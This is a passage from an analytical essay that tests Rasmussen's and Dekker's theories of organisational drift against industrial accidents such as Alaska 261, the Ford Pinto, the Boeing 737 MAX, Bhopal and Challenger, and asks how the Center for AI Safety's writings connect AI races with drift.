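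These calculations, like the earlier one for three layers, assume that the layers fail independently. If a staff shortage disabled all five layers on one day in a hundred, about 1 fault in 100 would get through, no matter how well the layers worked on other days.

Testing each layer separately can reveal the decay, since a tester will soon notice if a layer misses three faults in ten instead of one. Rasmussen notes that designers of nuclear plants depend on such tests. They assume staff will measure how often each defence fails, because nobody can measure the safety of the whole plant by waiting for meltdowns.

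### Dekker's drift into failure

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed Rasmussen's idea under the name "drift into failure". In *Why we need new accident models*, he describes a slow movement towards the edge of safe operation, driven by scarcity and competition. He emphasises that people see the benefit of cutting a corner at once but can't easily see how much safety they have lost. If a plane arrives early and lands safely, the decision that saved time seems safe too. People then treat the new routine as normal and depart a little further from it. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, likewise argues that organisations move towards higher risk because they measure performance over the short term, while safety can be seen only indirectly and over the long term.

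Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail failed. The screw needed regular greasing, and the recommended or scheduled interval had grown more than eightfold since the 1960s.

| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300–350 | Manufacturer's recommendation |
| 1985 | 700 | Greasing at every second "B check", a routine inspection every 350 hours |
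| 1987 | 1,000 | B checks now every 500 hours |
| 1988 | 1,000 | B checks abolished; greasing at every eighth "A check", every 125 hours |
| 1991 | 1,200 | A checks now every 150 hours |
| 1994 | 1,600 | A checks now every 200 hours |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | Greasing every eight months, with no limit on flight hours |

Several of these changes weren't obviously decisions about the screw. In 1987 the airline lengthened the time between B checks, and the greasing interval grew with it. The airline also measured wear on the screw less and less often, going from every 2,500 flight hours to about every 9,550. The regulator agreed to those changes, and Dekker says nobody broke any rules.

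The greasing intervals give a measured change with dates, which Rasmussen's map of Zeebrugge lacks. Two details fit the theory less well. The last change lengthened the interval by almost 60%, which is not a small adjustment. And when investigators recovered the screw, they found no evidence of adequate grease from the last scheduled greasing, so somebody had probably skipped that job or done it badly. The long interval made such a mistake more dangerous but doesn't explain why it happened.

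### Does drift need a rival?

Rasmussen's diagram doesn't include competitors. A worker may find an easier way to do a job, and a manager may have to stay within a budget, whether or not their organization has a rival. A monopoly or a government department could therefore drift too. The model also doesn't require anyone to know about the danger, break a rule or care more about speed than safety.

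Rasmussen cites traffic research that found drivers compensating for anti-lock brakes by changing how they drove, though most of them were presumably under no competitive pressure. He suggests that drivers respond to how the car handles and stay close to the point where they would lose control. They get some warning from the car as they approach that point, but a worker in a plant with many layers of protection may get none.

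Rasmussen writes a great deal about competition. He attributes the Zeebrugge disaster, along with Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, to pressure for cost-effectiveness in "an aggressive, competitive environment". He also thinks competition weakened the outside checks on shipping. In the depressed market of the 1980s, it neutralised the insurers and national authorities who might have insisted on higher standards. Shipowners also influenced the classification societies that certify ships.

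Rasmussen also mentions other pressures, especially rapid technological change. Managers adapt to new technology more slowly than engineers do, and lawmakers are slower still. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed safety rules, and by then an industry might have changed its equipment.

A rival can fit into Rasmussen's diagram in two ways. It can make managers push harder for efficiency. It can also cut prices, which moves the boundary of economic failure inwards and leaves fewer safe ways to stay in business. Either way, competition would speed up a drift that could also happen without it.

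### A simulated organisation

In 2021 Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's diagram into a computer simulation. Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues explain the simulation and adapt it to shipping in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (2022). Morrison and Wears reduced the diagram to a single line, where higher is safer. Safety pressure pushes the organisation up the line, and efficiency pressure, which in their version includes workload, pushes it down. The organisation also makes *excursions*, temporary dips towards danger.

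Because the organisation doesn't know where the real safety boundary is, it sets a warning line some way above it. Cook and Rasmussen had used the same idea in *Going Solid*, a paper on patient safety. Suppose the real boundary is at 20 and the warning line is at 40. The organisation drops to 35, and nothing bad happens. People are alarmed at first and pull back. But they have also learned that 35 seems safe, so they lower the warning line and let things go further next time before they worry.

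Managers also come to expect lower costs after a period of cheaper operation without an accident, so the pressure for efficiency grows. Both processes reinforce themselves, and neither involves a competitor. In the simulations, the organisation drifted towards danger much as Rasmussen had described.

Nizar and colleagues treated workload separately, because overworked sailors take shortcuts that managers on shore don't hear about. They compared a company whose managers didn't know about these shortcuts with one whose managers did, and ran each version 100 times for each of four periods. The table gives the average number of accidents per run.

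| Length of run | Managers don't know | Managers know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 |

In the longer runs, companies with well-informed managers had about 40% fewer accidents than those with uninformed managers, though they still had one roughly every two years. The first year looks deceptively safe. If companies with uninformed managers averaged 0.40 accidents in their 100 one-year runs, at least 60 of those runs had none. Over 15 years, these companies averaged 0.87 accidents a year.

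The simulation shows that Rasmussen's account is coherent. If success makes people less cautious and their managers more demanding, an organisation can drift into accidents that nobody chose to risk. But the accident figures don't describe any real fleet, because Nizar and colleagues based the variables on theory and assumptions, and the units don't correspond to anything measurable.

### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

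An organisation often doesn't know where its safety boundary is. Nizar and colleagues say it finds out only by having an accident. If so, a theory about drifting towards the boundary may not be much use before an accident happens. Rasmussen thought that whether the boundary can be found without an accident depends on the technology. Engineers can work out in advance what a nuclear or chemical plant needs to run safely, but he regarded doing the same for less structured work as an unsolved research problem.

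It may be enough to know the direction of travel. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that the engineer Nancy Leveson concluded that organisations can detect migration by watching leading indicators, or early signs of rising risk. The greasing interval at Alaska Airlines could have been one, though a longer interval isn't always dangerous. The manufacturer advised airlines to measure wear on the screw every 3,600 flight hours. Alaska Airlines' limit in 1985 was 2,500, so it could have waited somewhat longer and still followed the advice.

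People can tell a sensible saving from a dangerous one only if they know roughly where the limit is. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, proposes measuring drift in software against limits that engineers declare in advance, but this doesn't help when nobody knows what limit to declare.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. An airline changes many procedures in thirty years, and after a crash investigators pick out the ones that led to it. Other airlines may have lengthened the same greasing intervals and never lost a plane. Dekker warns that decisions that look bad after an accident looked normal at the time. His warning also applies to drift, because the trend in the greasing intervals is much easier to see once someone knows which part broke.

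According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), supporters of normal accident theory, which holds that some complex systems will inevitably have accidents, made a similar complaint about an earlier theory of how disasters develop. Snook responded with the idea of "practical drift", in which groups gradually replace official procedures with their own habits. This may do little harm until a sudden event forces the groups to work closely together. Snook's idea better indicates when drift becomes dangerous, but it was also developed by studying past accidents.

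Marcus and Nichols (1999) answer the hindsight objection better in *On the Edge*. They studied drift within the safety border at two nuclear power plants over several years, rather than working backwards from a disaster. They concluded that an organisation can drift towards disaster unless it keeps enough resources to learn from unusual events. Researchers can therefore study drift before an accident happens, although two plants are far too few to show how often drift leads to one.

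The theory may also be too flexible to refute, since any accident can be attributed to drift, and the absence of one to drift that hasn't gone far enough yet or that safety campaigns have held back. Rasmussen discusses research on aircraft carriers, whose crews achieved high reliability because they kept learning and reorganising themselves, but he doesn't treat them as a counterexample. Since he never specifies how strong the opposing pressures are, he can explain both the carriers and the ferry.

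To make Rasmussen's account testable, researchers would have to choose their measurements in advance. They could record inspection intervals at many airlines and predict that the intervals will lengthen fastest where budgets are tightest, and that more near misses will follow. If the intervals stayed the same for decades under heavy pressure, the prediction would be wrong.

Rasmussen thought that industries such as aviation had become safer because people analysed each major accident and improved their designs. He didn't believe the crudest version of the drift account, in which every commercial industry slides steadily towards disaster. The long improvement in aviation safety that Boudry and Friederich describe refutes that version.

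### One type of hazard at a time

Rasmussen distinguishes three types of hazard. On a building site, small accidents happen often, so managers can count injuries and see whether safety is getting worse. Plane crashes and hotel fires are rarer, but investigators can learn from each one which defences to improve. A nuclear meltdown is so rare and so destructive that nobody can learn by trial and error how to prevent it. Engineers have to predict how one could happen and build several independent defences against it. An organisation that manages this last type of hazard can probably drift for longest without noticing, because it has so few accidents to learn from.

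For this reason Rasmussen insists that control "cannot be studied at a general level across systems". For each type of hazard, researchers must find out who controls it, what they are trying to achieve, what they know about its actual state, and whether they are able and willing to keep it safe. The three-boundary diagram suggests what to look for in a new industry, but it can't establish that the industry is drifting.

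A catastrophe caused by AI, like a nuclear meltdown, would do too much harm for people to learn how to prevent it by trial and error. But Rasmussen's approach to meltdowns relies on a well-defined danger and a stable plant whose failures engineers can predict. AI developers replace their systems every few months and often discover what a new one can do only after building it.

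## Where does the Center connect races with drift?

The Center's clearest statement that competition can cause drift is two sentences in Hendrycks's textbook. Hendrycks writes that competitive pressure may lead employees to skip safety checks, and that if no accident soon follows, developers may start to think such caution is unnecessary. Employees could skip checks in any race. The change in what developers believe is drift, because people who have come to see a check as useless don't think they are giving anything up when they drop it. The Center's earlier texts mostly discuss races and drift separately.

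### How Rasmussen entered the Center's work

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika took their account of organisations mainly from Nancy Leveson and didn't cite Rasmussen, though Leveson shares his view that systems migrate towards danger. They also adapted her diagram of the controls around a hazardous operation. They listed productivity and competition pressures alongside other influences on safety, such as less frequent inspections and poor monitoring tools, but didn't say that one influence might act through another. In a passage about software that detects unusual behaviour, they wrote of a system that "drifts into a more hazardous state", but they seem to have meant the machine more than the people running it.

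A year later Hendrycks and colleagues cited Rasmussen once in the *Overview*, as reference 143, a 1996 conference paper with the same title as his 1997 article. The citation comes near the end, in a discussion of how different risks connect, rather than in the sections on AI races or organisations. There they warn that ignoring present harms "normalizes them and could lead us to 'drift into danger'". Those harms include disinformation, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. The appendix, which answers common questions about AI risk, doesn't return to the idea.

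"Us" in that sentence means society, and no company in the passage is cutting its safety margin to keep up with a rival. Borrowing Rasmussen's idea is partly reasonable, since people who live with a harm for years may stop treating it as a warning. But Rasmussen described people who changed how they worked because it saved money or effort. It's harder to say whose habits change when a whole society gets used to disinformation, or what those people save by changing.

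The section on races gives its own account of unnoticed change, which doesn't draw on Rasmussen. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that people will hand over one decision after another to AI, partly to compete and partly for convenience, until they depend on it completely, and they write that this may happen without any conscious decision. Their story about automated warfare shows that a gradual loss of safety is not always drift, because people also lose control little by little, but the generals know the danger at every stage.

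Another example in the *Overview* comes closer to drift under competition. An intense race and weak organisational safety lead a research team to mistake improvements in a model's general abilities for improvements in safety. This speeds up development, leaving less time to learn how to control the models and adding to the pressure on everyone else. The team members think they are doing safety work, so they don't knowingly trade safety for speed.

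It is easy to mistake gains in capability for gains in safety. Companies often train models to satisfy users, which makes the models less likely to produce toxic language, a common measure of safety. But users also prefer smarter assistants, so the same training makes the models more capable and possibly more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain why a race would make this confusion worse. Perhaps a team in a hurry is more willing to accept a measure of safety that rises as the product improves.

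### Three accident models in the textbook

The textbook covers all this at far greater length. Its chapter on safety engineering presents three accounts of how systems move towards accidents, but only one lists competition as a cause.

| Account | What gets worse | Causes named in the textbook's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's risk management framework | Behaviour and working conditions | "Environmental pressures", with no examples |
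| Leveson's STAMP | The controls that keep a system safe | Wear and tear, competitive pressures |
| Dekker's drift into failure | Procedures, through a series of small decisions | None in particular |

Hendrycks describes Rasmussen's six levels of control, which run from government down through regulators, the company, its managers and its frontline workers to the work itself. He leaves out Rasmussen's three-boundary diagram and the pressures in it, as well as the scarcity and competition that Dekker thought caused drift. A student who read only these two summaries would learn that organisations drift towards danger, but not why a rival might make them drift faster.

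The connection comes from Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation sets limits on the level below and needs feedback on whether people are keeping to them. Hendrycks tells analysts to describe four things: the safety limits and who enforces them, how enforcement can decay, what operators need to know, and the political and cultural setting. The two sentences about competition are in the part on how enforcement can decay.

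The Center's passages connecting races with drift are too brief to show how a rival's behaviour could change what people inside a company believe. Leveson's theory can help explain this. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, anyone in control of a process needs the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, a goal that includes safety limits, and an accurate model of how the process works. Leveson thinks accidents often occur when that model no longer matches reality.

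Suppose a committee decides whether a company may release a new AI model. The committee wants to stop dangerous models and can delay a launch, but it relies on a report from the company's testers. Suppose also that one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and that each week of testing has a 20% chance of finding it. Ten weeks of testing will find the ability in 89% of the models that have it. If a rival launches early and managers cut testing to two weeks, that figure falls to 36%.

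The committee has the same goal and power as before, but less information. A model with a clean report had a 1.2% chance of being dangerous when testing lasted ten weeks, and has a 6.6% chance now that it lasts two. If the committee reads a clean report as it always has, it will underestimate the danger by a factor of more than five.

Shorter tests also make the models look safer. With ten weeks of testing, 91% of models get a clean report, and with two weeks 96% do. Managers who don't think about the reason may conclude that the models are improving and that even two weeks is more than they need. They may have made the first cut knowingly, to keep up with a rival, but its misleading results could lead them to cut again even if the rival had disappeared.

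This is only an illustration, and a careful committee would allow for the shorter tests. But it shows how the textbook's two sentences could both be true, because competition takes away some of the information people would need to notice its effects on them.

### The leaked model

After these accident models, the textbook has a section called "Drift into Failure and Existential Risks". Its main example begins with a race between AI developers. One company cuts spending on information security, and someone leaks or steals a powerful model. A malicious user then gets the model and uses it to release a deadly pathogen. Hendrycks points out that the race contributed to this disaster indirectly, by making malicious use more likely. It would have been a direct cause if the company had sold an unsafe product.

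Hendrycks and colleagues give an earlier version of the example in the *Overview*, where they say that the race increases organisational risk, which makes malicious use more likely. The textbook puts the example under the heading of drift but no longer mentions organisational risk by name.

The example doesn't require drift, despite the heading. A single budget cut would be enough, and the executives might know what they were risking. The example is also a simple chain of events, the kind of explanation that Hendrycks criticises a few pages earlier as inadequate for complex systems. It would be a case of drift if the company trimmed its security budget a little each year, saw no theft, and treated each smaller budget as normal when making the next cut.

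Hendrycks uses "drift" more broadly here, to mean many minor events combining into a disaster nobody could have predicted. Rasmussen's analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry accident partly fits this meaning, but in his account a steady pressure pushes many of the decisions in the same direction. The nearest equivalent to that pressure in this part of the textbook is war or social upheaval, which could lead people to put off AI safety while they deal with urgent threats, and to give AI systems more power, hoping they will help.

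The example also complicates the Center's claim that a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Suppose the company has a 1% chance of a leak each year without a race and a 4% chance with one. Ending the race would prevent three-quarters of the leaks and so three-quarters of the attacks. But stopping every malicious user would prevent all of the attacks, and so would perfect security. These shares add up to 275%, so nobody can rank the causes by dividing the disasters among them. The claim makes more sense as a judgement about which change would prevent the most harm, given how feasible each one is.

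### One process in two categories

The Center divides AI risk into four types, which makes the connection between races and drift harder to see. It labels races "environmental/structural" and organisational risks "accidental". Hendrycks and colleagues begin their discussion of organisations by arguing that catastrophes occur even when competitive pressure is low, citing several famous accidents. Even if they are right, competition and organisational failure may not be separate causes when both are present.

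In Rasmussen's model, competition from a rival causes harm by tightening an organisation's budgets and bringing its deadlines forward. A race can therefore start the sequence of events that ends in an organisational accident.

In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues call the four sources "proximate causes", or the causes closest to the harm. The term fits a terrorist with a pathogen better than a race, because a race hurts nobody until some organisation releases, leaks or loses control of something. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika avoided this difficulty by sorting risks by scale, which let them place competition both inside organisations and in society as a whole.

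The later division does have practical advantages, and it is a sensible way to begin a paper for the general public. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to identify sources of risk that call for different kinds of action; a treaty between rivals, for example, won't catch a bug in code. They also acknowledge that the four sources interact, and give the leaked model as one example.

But treating races and organisations separately splits up remedies that may depend on one another. The Center's suggestions include regulation and international agreements for races, and internal audits and a chief risk officer for organisations. The auditors and the risk officer would work for a company in the race, and their colleagues would still have the same reasons to want a quick answer.

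The textbook also treats races and drift separately. In the chapter on safety engineering, Hendrycks mentions races to lower standards but refers readers to the chapter on collective action problems. That chapter uses game theory to explain why rivals would knowingly cut their precautions, while the accident models explain how people stop noticing the cuts.

### Criticism from system safety

Specialists in system safety, the engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of a whole organisation and its technology, say AI researchers have neglected the lessons of that tradition. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, lists seven of Leveson's lessons that people working on AI had yet to absorb. The sixth, for which Dobbe cites Rasmussen, is that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk. To catch this in time, Dobbe recommends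 regular audits, incident investigations, and reporting systems that staff can use without fear of punishment.

Dobbe was criticizing a different text, the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei and others. Amodei's group drew on 170 papers and proposed classifying accidents by where the technical design process went wrong. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe tested this approach by matching three of the group's problems to real cases and looking for what the classification left out.

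Predictive policing illustrates their concern. Developers may adjust a crime-prediction model to meet a statistical standard of fairness. But if officers already patrol certain neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests may become the data for the next model. Adjusting the model alone can't fix this. Dobbe (2025) repeated the complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report, in which an international group of experts reviewed the evidence.

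*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others as an example of the mistaken belief that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety. ("AUC" is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) Whether or not this criticism is fair to the 2021 paper, it doesn't fit the Center's main texts. Hendrycks and Mazeika based their 2022 paper on methods that had already worked in dozens of industries, and the textbook explains Leveson's model at some length.

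Another of their objections does apply to the *Overview*, which recommends the "Swiss cheese model", a picture of defence in depth in which every layer has holes. Kroll and colleagues call this an older model that assumes failures are random. If competition weakens every layer at once, the holes all grow at the same time. Hendrycks's textbook answers this objection. It lists the idea that major accidents come from random events coinciding as an old assumption, and replaces it with Leveson's view that systems migrate towards higher risk.

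Kroll and colleagues also complain that AI safety concentrates on components, such as a model's score on a safety test, when the danger lies in how people and machines work together. This is partly true of the 2022 paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika write about safety culture and the resources of safety teams, but their practical advice is to measure whether a technique improves a model's safety more than its general abilities. They could reply that they were advising people who build models, who can't do much about how a company is run. The *Overview* goes further, suggesting, for example, that an internal audit team should report directly to the board and that at least 30% of a developer's research scientists should work on safety.

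Kroll and colleagues would warn that such measures can become empty rituals. An official critic who lacks independence, information or influence may only make it look as though someone is checking. The Center's own story about a weak safety culture includes an example, a chief risk officer whom the company hired only to comply with regulation. Kroll and colleagues think the outcome depends on whether an organisation has agreed in advance to treat a serious warning as decisive. Large internet companies sometimes do this for reliability. They set a limit on how often a service may fail and delay new features if it is exceeded.

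The deepest disagreement is over whether to discuss disasters from hypothetical future AI. Kroll and colleagues reject such discussion, especially when it distracts from how harm arises in specific, existing systems. Rasmussen's insistence on studying one type of hazard at a time gives them some support. But Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. If AI is similar, engineers who wait for a finished system will be too late to influence most of those decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue, in the passage where they cite Rasmussen, against treating present and future harms as competing concerns, since present harms can grow into future ones.

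In their critique, Kroll and colleagues concede that it's an open question whether their own method, STAMP, will work for AI, because developers train a model on examples instead of specifying step by step what it should do. They also worry that people will assume a system is safe if it passes a STAMP analysis.

They also don't connect races with drift much more closely than the Center does. Their table of lessons from past disasters lists drift under "poor risk perception" and talk of an "AI race" under "permanent rush cultures", in which teams that fall behind make up the time by cutting into safety margins. One of their examples is the submarine USS Scorpion, which was lost after the US Navy shortened its overhaul and left out safety-critical work to return it to service sooner during the Cold War. The cause of the sinking is still disputed. Even if the missing work was to blame, the Navy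 shortened the overhaul deliberately, so the case is better evidence that rivalry can reduce a safety margin than that people fail to notice the reduction.

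## Do the industrial accidents it cites show competition eroding safety?

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Ford Pinto fires, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Bhopal gas leak to show that competition undermines safety. They also cite disasters they think happened under little competitive pressure, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl nuclear accident. The evidence that pressure from a rival contributed is strong for Boeing, mixed for Ford and weak for Bhopal. NASA was under heavy pressure before it launched Challenger, but most of it didn't come from a rival.

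### The Ford Pinto

Foreign carmakers took a growing share of the American market in the 1960s, and Ford responded with a plan to design and build a new small car in only 25 months. That car, the Pinto, had its petrol tank close to the rear bumper, where a collision could rupture it and start a fire. Hendrycks and colleagues write that such fires caused many deaths and injuries, for which a jury found Ford liable.

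The best-known verdict came from a crash in May 1972, when a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles an hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

Ford appealed and lost. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, the appeal judge, Tamura (1981), called the Pinto a "rush project" in which styling came before engineering. Ford wanted the car to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The styling left only 9 or 10 inches of crushable space behind the rear axle, where the tank sat. In Ford's tests, crashes at 21 miles an hour punctured the tank. Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour for $15.30 a car,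 less than 1% of the target price. Harley Copp, who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and went ahead to save money.

On this account, Ford's managers knowingly made a trade-off. But Tamura was reviewing a verdict, and appeal judges must resolve conflicts in the evidence in favour of the side that won. One document that supported Copp's testimony described the savings from delaying the repairs. It came from a meeting in April 1971, when the Pinto was already on sale, so it is good evidence of what managers knew before Ford built Gray's car that October, but weaker evidence of what they knew when they launched the model.

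The law professor Gary Schwartz challenged the popular version of the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Its most notorious document is a Ford calculation that valued a human life at $200,000 and found that preventing fires would cost $137 million but bring only $49.5 million in benefits. Schwartz pointed out that the calculation concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered American vehicles in general. Ford had prepared it for the safety regulator, which had supplied the value of a life.

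Schwartz also thought that people had exaggerated the number of deaths. Mark Dowie's *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977) estimated that Pinto fires had killed between 500 and 900 people. Schwartz put the number of deaths from rear-end fires at 27, according to WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto*.

The philosopher John Danley gives more of Schwartz's figures in *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005). Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire for every million Pintos in use, compared with 7.3 for all small cars. The Pinto's overall death rate was also slightly below the average for its class. But its rate of deaths in rear-end fires, the accidents that made it notorious, was about 22% above that of comparable cars. That comparison is rough, because the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no petrol tank at the back, and because later Pintos had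 a safer design.

These figures make Ford look less unusual, but they don't rule out competition as a cause. If every maker of small cars was economising on safety, an average car could still have been dangerous. The Chevrolet Vega is a better reason for doubt, because it passed rear-end crash tests that the Pinto failed, even though General Motors faced the same foreign competition as Ford. So while competition may explain why Ford hurried, it doesn't explain why Ford left out $15.30 worth of parts.

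In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, Lee and Ermann (1999) use original documents and interviews to argue that nobody at Ford ever decided to market an unsafe car. They describe the Pinto as the routine result of work by separate departments, within a wider network of companies and regulators. This resembles Rasmussen's account of the Zeebrugge ferry. It is harder to reconcile with the court's finding that the test results had reached the executives who approved production, but they may have known the results without thinking the car was unsafe. The federal standard it failed was only a proposal at the time, and they could have thought of the Pinto as an ordinary small car.

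### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's decision to build the 737 MAX is much better evidence for the Center, because the company changed its plans soon after its rival won over a major customer. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, promising that its new engines would use up to 15% less fuel. The following month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that the company would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade rather than put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. By August Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines.

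The fullest account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. The new engines were too large to fit in the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the plane had two. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the plane crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

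Competition affected pilot training as well as the design. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive sessions in a simulator, and Boeing made this a design objective. It had reportedly promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per plane if simulator training was necessary. Airlines would normally have paid for this precaution, but with the rebate, requiring it would also cost Boeing money directly.

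This objective influenced other decisions. Managers left out a backup system for estimating airspeed, partly because it might have led the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to require simulator training. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed not to present MCAS as a new function, for fear of extra costs and training. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test.

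Boeing's managers knowingly limited pilot training to help sales, but it's less clear that they knew how much safety they were giving up. They assumed that pilots would recognise the problem quickly, even though the simulator test suggested otherwise. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

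Some evidence also suggests a slower change. Current and former employees told the committee that after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, schedules and costs gradually replaced engineering as the main concern. Looking back after two crashes, they may remember the decline as steadier than it was. But in 2016, before either crash, Boeing surveyed the employees it had authorised to check its work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

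Some of the pressure came from investors rather than Airbus. One analyst estimated that a new plane would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the old one about $3 billion. Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, about six times the difference. But more money couldn't easily have made up for lost time, because a new plane would have arrived years after the A320neo and American Airlines wasn't willing to wait.

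Airbus faced the same competition and also needed new engines, but its A320neo had no comparable pair of crashes. One reason is that the A320 sat higher off the ground, which left more room for larger engines. Competition pushed both companies to modernise old designs quickly, and it did more damage at Boeing, whose design was harder to modernise.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, tonnes of poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The leak killed thousands of people. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the company had neglected maintenance and training as profits fell, and that people often attribute this neglect to competitive pressure.

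The plant was certainly losing money. It had never sold as much pesticide as planned, partly because drought had left farmers with less to spend and partly because they could buy cheaper products. Managers reduced the crews that ran the most dangerous unit. Months before the leak, they shut down the refrigeration system meant to keep the chemical cool. On the night of the leak, the flare tower, which should have burned off escaping gas, was not working because workers had removed a corroded pipe.

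Rivals contributed to these losses, but nobody at Bhopal was racing. The plant was making pesticide below capacity, and a faster schedule would not have helped. Rasmussen's diagram fits this case well, because the plant was close to the boundary of economic failure and managers saved money in ways that moved it towards the safety boundary. A fall in demand could have had the same effect on a company with no competitors.

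The managers must have known that they were cutting costs, and in 1982 inspectors from the American parent company had warned of a risk of serious leaks. But the managers probably didn't weigh the combined effect of the cuts. Someone could have turned off the refrigeration counting on the flare, while someone else approved the repair to the flare counting on the refrigeration. Union Carbide has always argued that an employee sabotaged the plant by putting water into the tank, while other investigators think the water got in during routine cleaning. Either way, the missing safeguards made the leak much worse.

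### Challenger

Seven astronauts died when Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through the joint.

Hendrycks and colleagues are mostly right that the space race was no longer driving NASA. The agency did compete with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites, but the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident emphasised the United States' reliance on the shuttle as its main way of reaching space. The commission concluded that this reliance had put NASA under "relentless pressure" to fly more often. In 1985 NASA flew nine missions and was planning for 24 a year by 1990. The pressure therefore came partly from the shuttle having so few rivals. With more rockets available, NASA could have delayed a launch without holding up so many of the country's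 satellites.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying why NASA kept flying the space shuttle despite damage to its O-ring seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules while their idea of an acceptable risk changed. She had expected to find that they broke the rules to keep to the schedule. Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed the damage and decided it was tolerable, and the shuttle flew again. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, and the shuttle case is one of the best-documented examples of drift in any industry.

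NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without a fatal accident before the Challenger disaster, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely.

However, in July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that the seals could cause a loss of life. The same month, NASA formally listed the problem as a reason not to launch, but then waived the restriction before every flight. On the evening before the accident, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching in temperatures below 53°F. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The commission concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer.

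In explaining that last evening, Vaughan emphasises that the engineers couldn't back up their fears with the kind of data NASA's culture required, while the commission put more weight on Thiokol's commercial interests. Both accounts could be true. Years of accepted damage had made the engineers' warning sound weaker than it was, and the managers had a business reason to treat it as weak.

The later loss of the shuttle Columbia, in 2003, is even clearer evidence that this kind of pressure can arise without a rival. Before the accident, NASA had given managers a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station, which it was building in partnership with its old rival, Russia. Senior managers at Boeing, which was competing with Airbus, also used countdown clocks, installing them in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing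 and FAA failures*.

### Chernobyl

The sources disagree most directly about Chernobyl. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a state-run project without the pressures of international competition, while Rasmussen lists it among the accidents he blames on competitive cost-cutting. They can't both be right unless they mean different things by competition. Hendrycks and colleagues have the better case, because the Soviet plant had targets to meet but no other company could take its customers.

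In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait because the grid needed the plant's power. The delay lasted about nine hours and left the test to a night shift that had not prepared for it. This was a mild form of production pressure.

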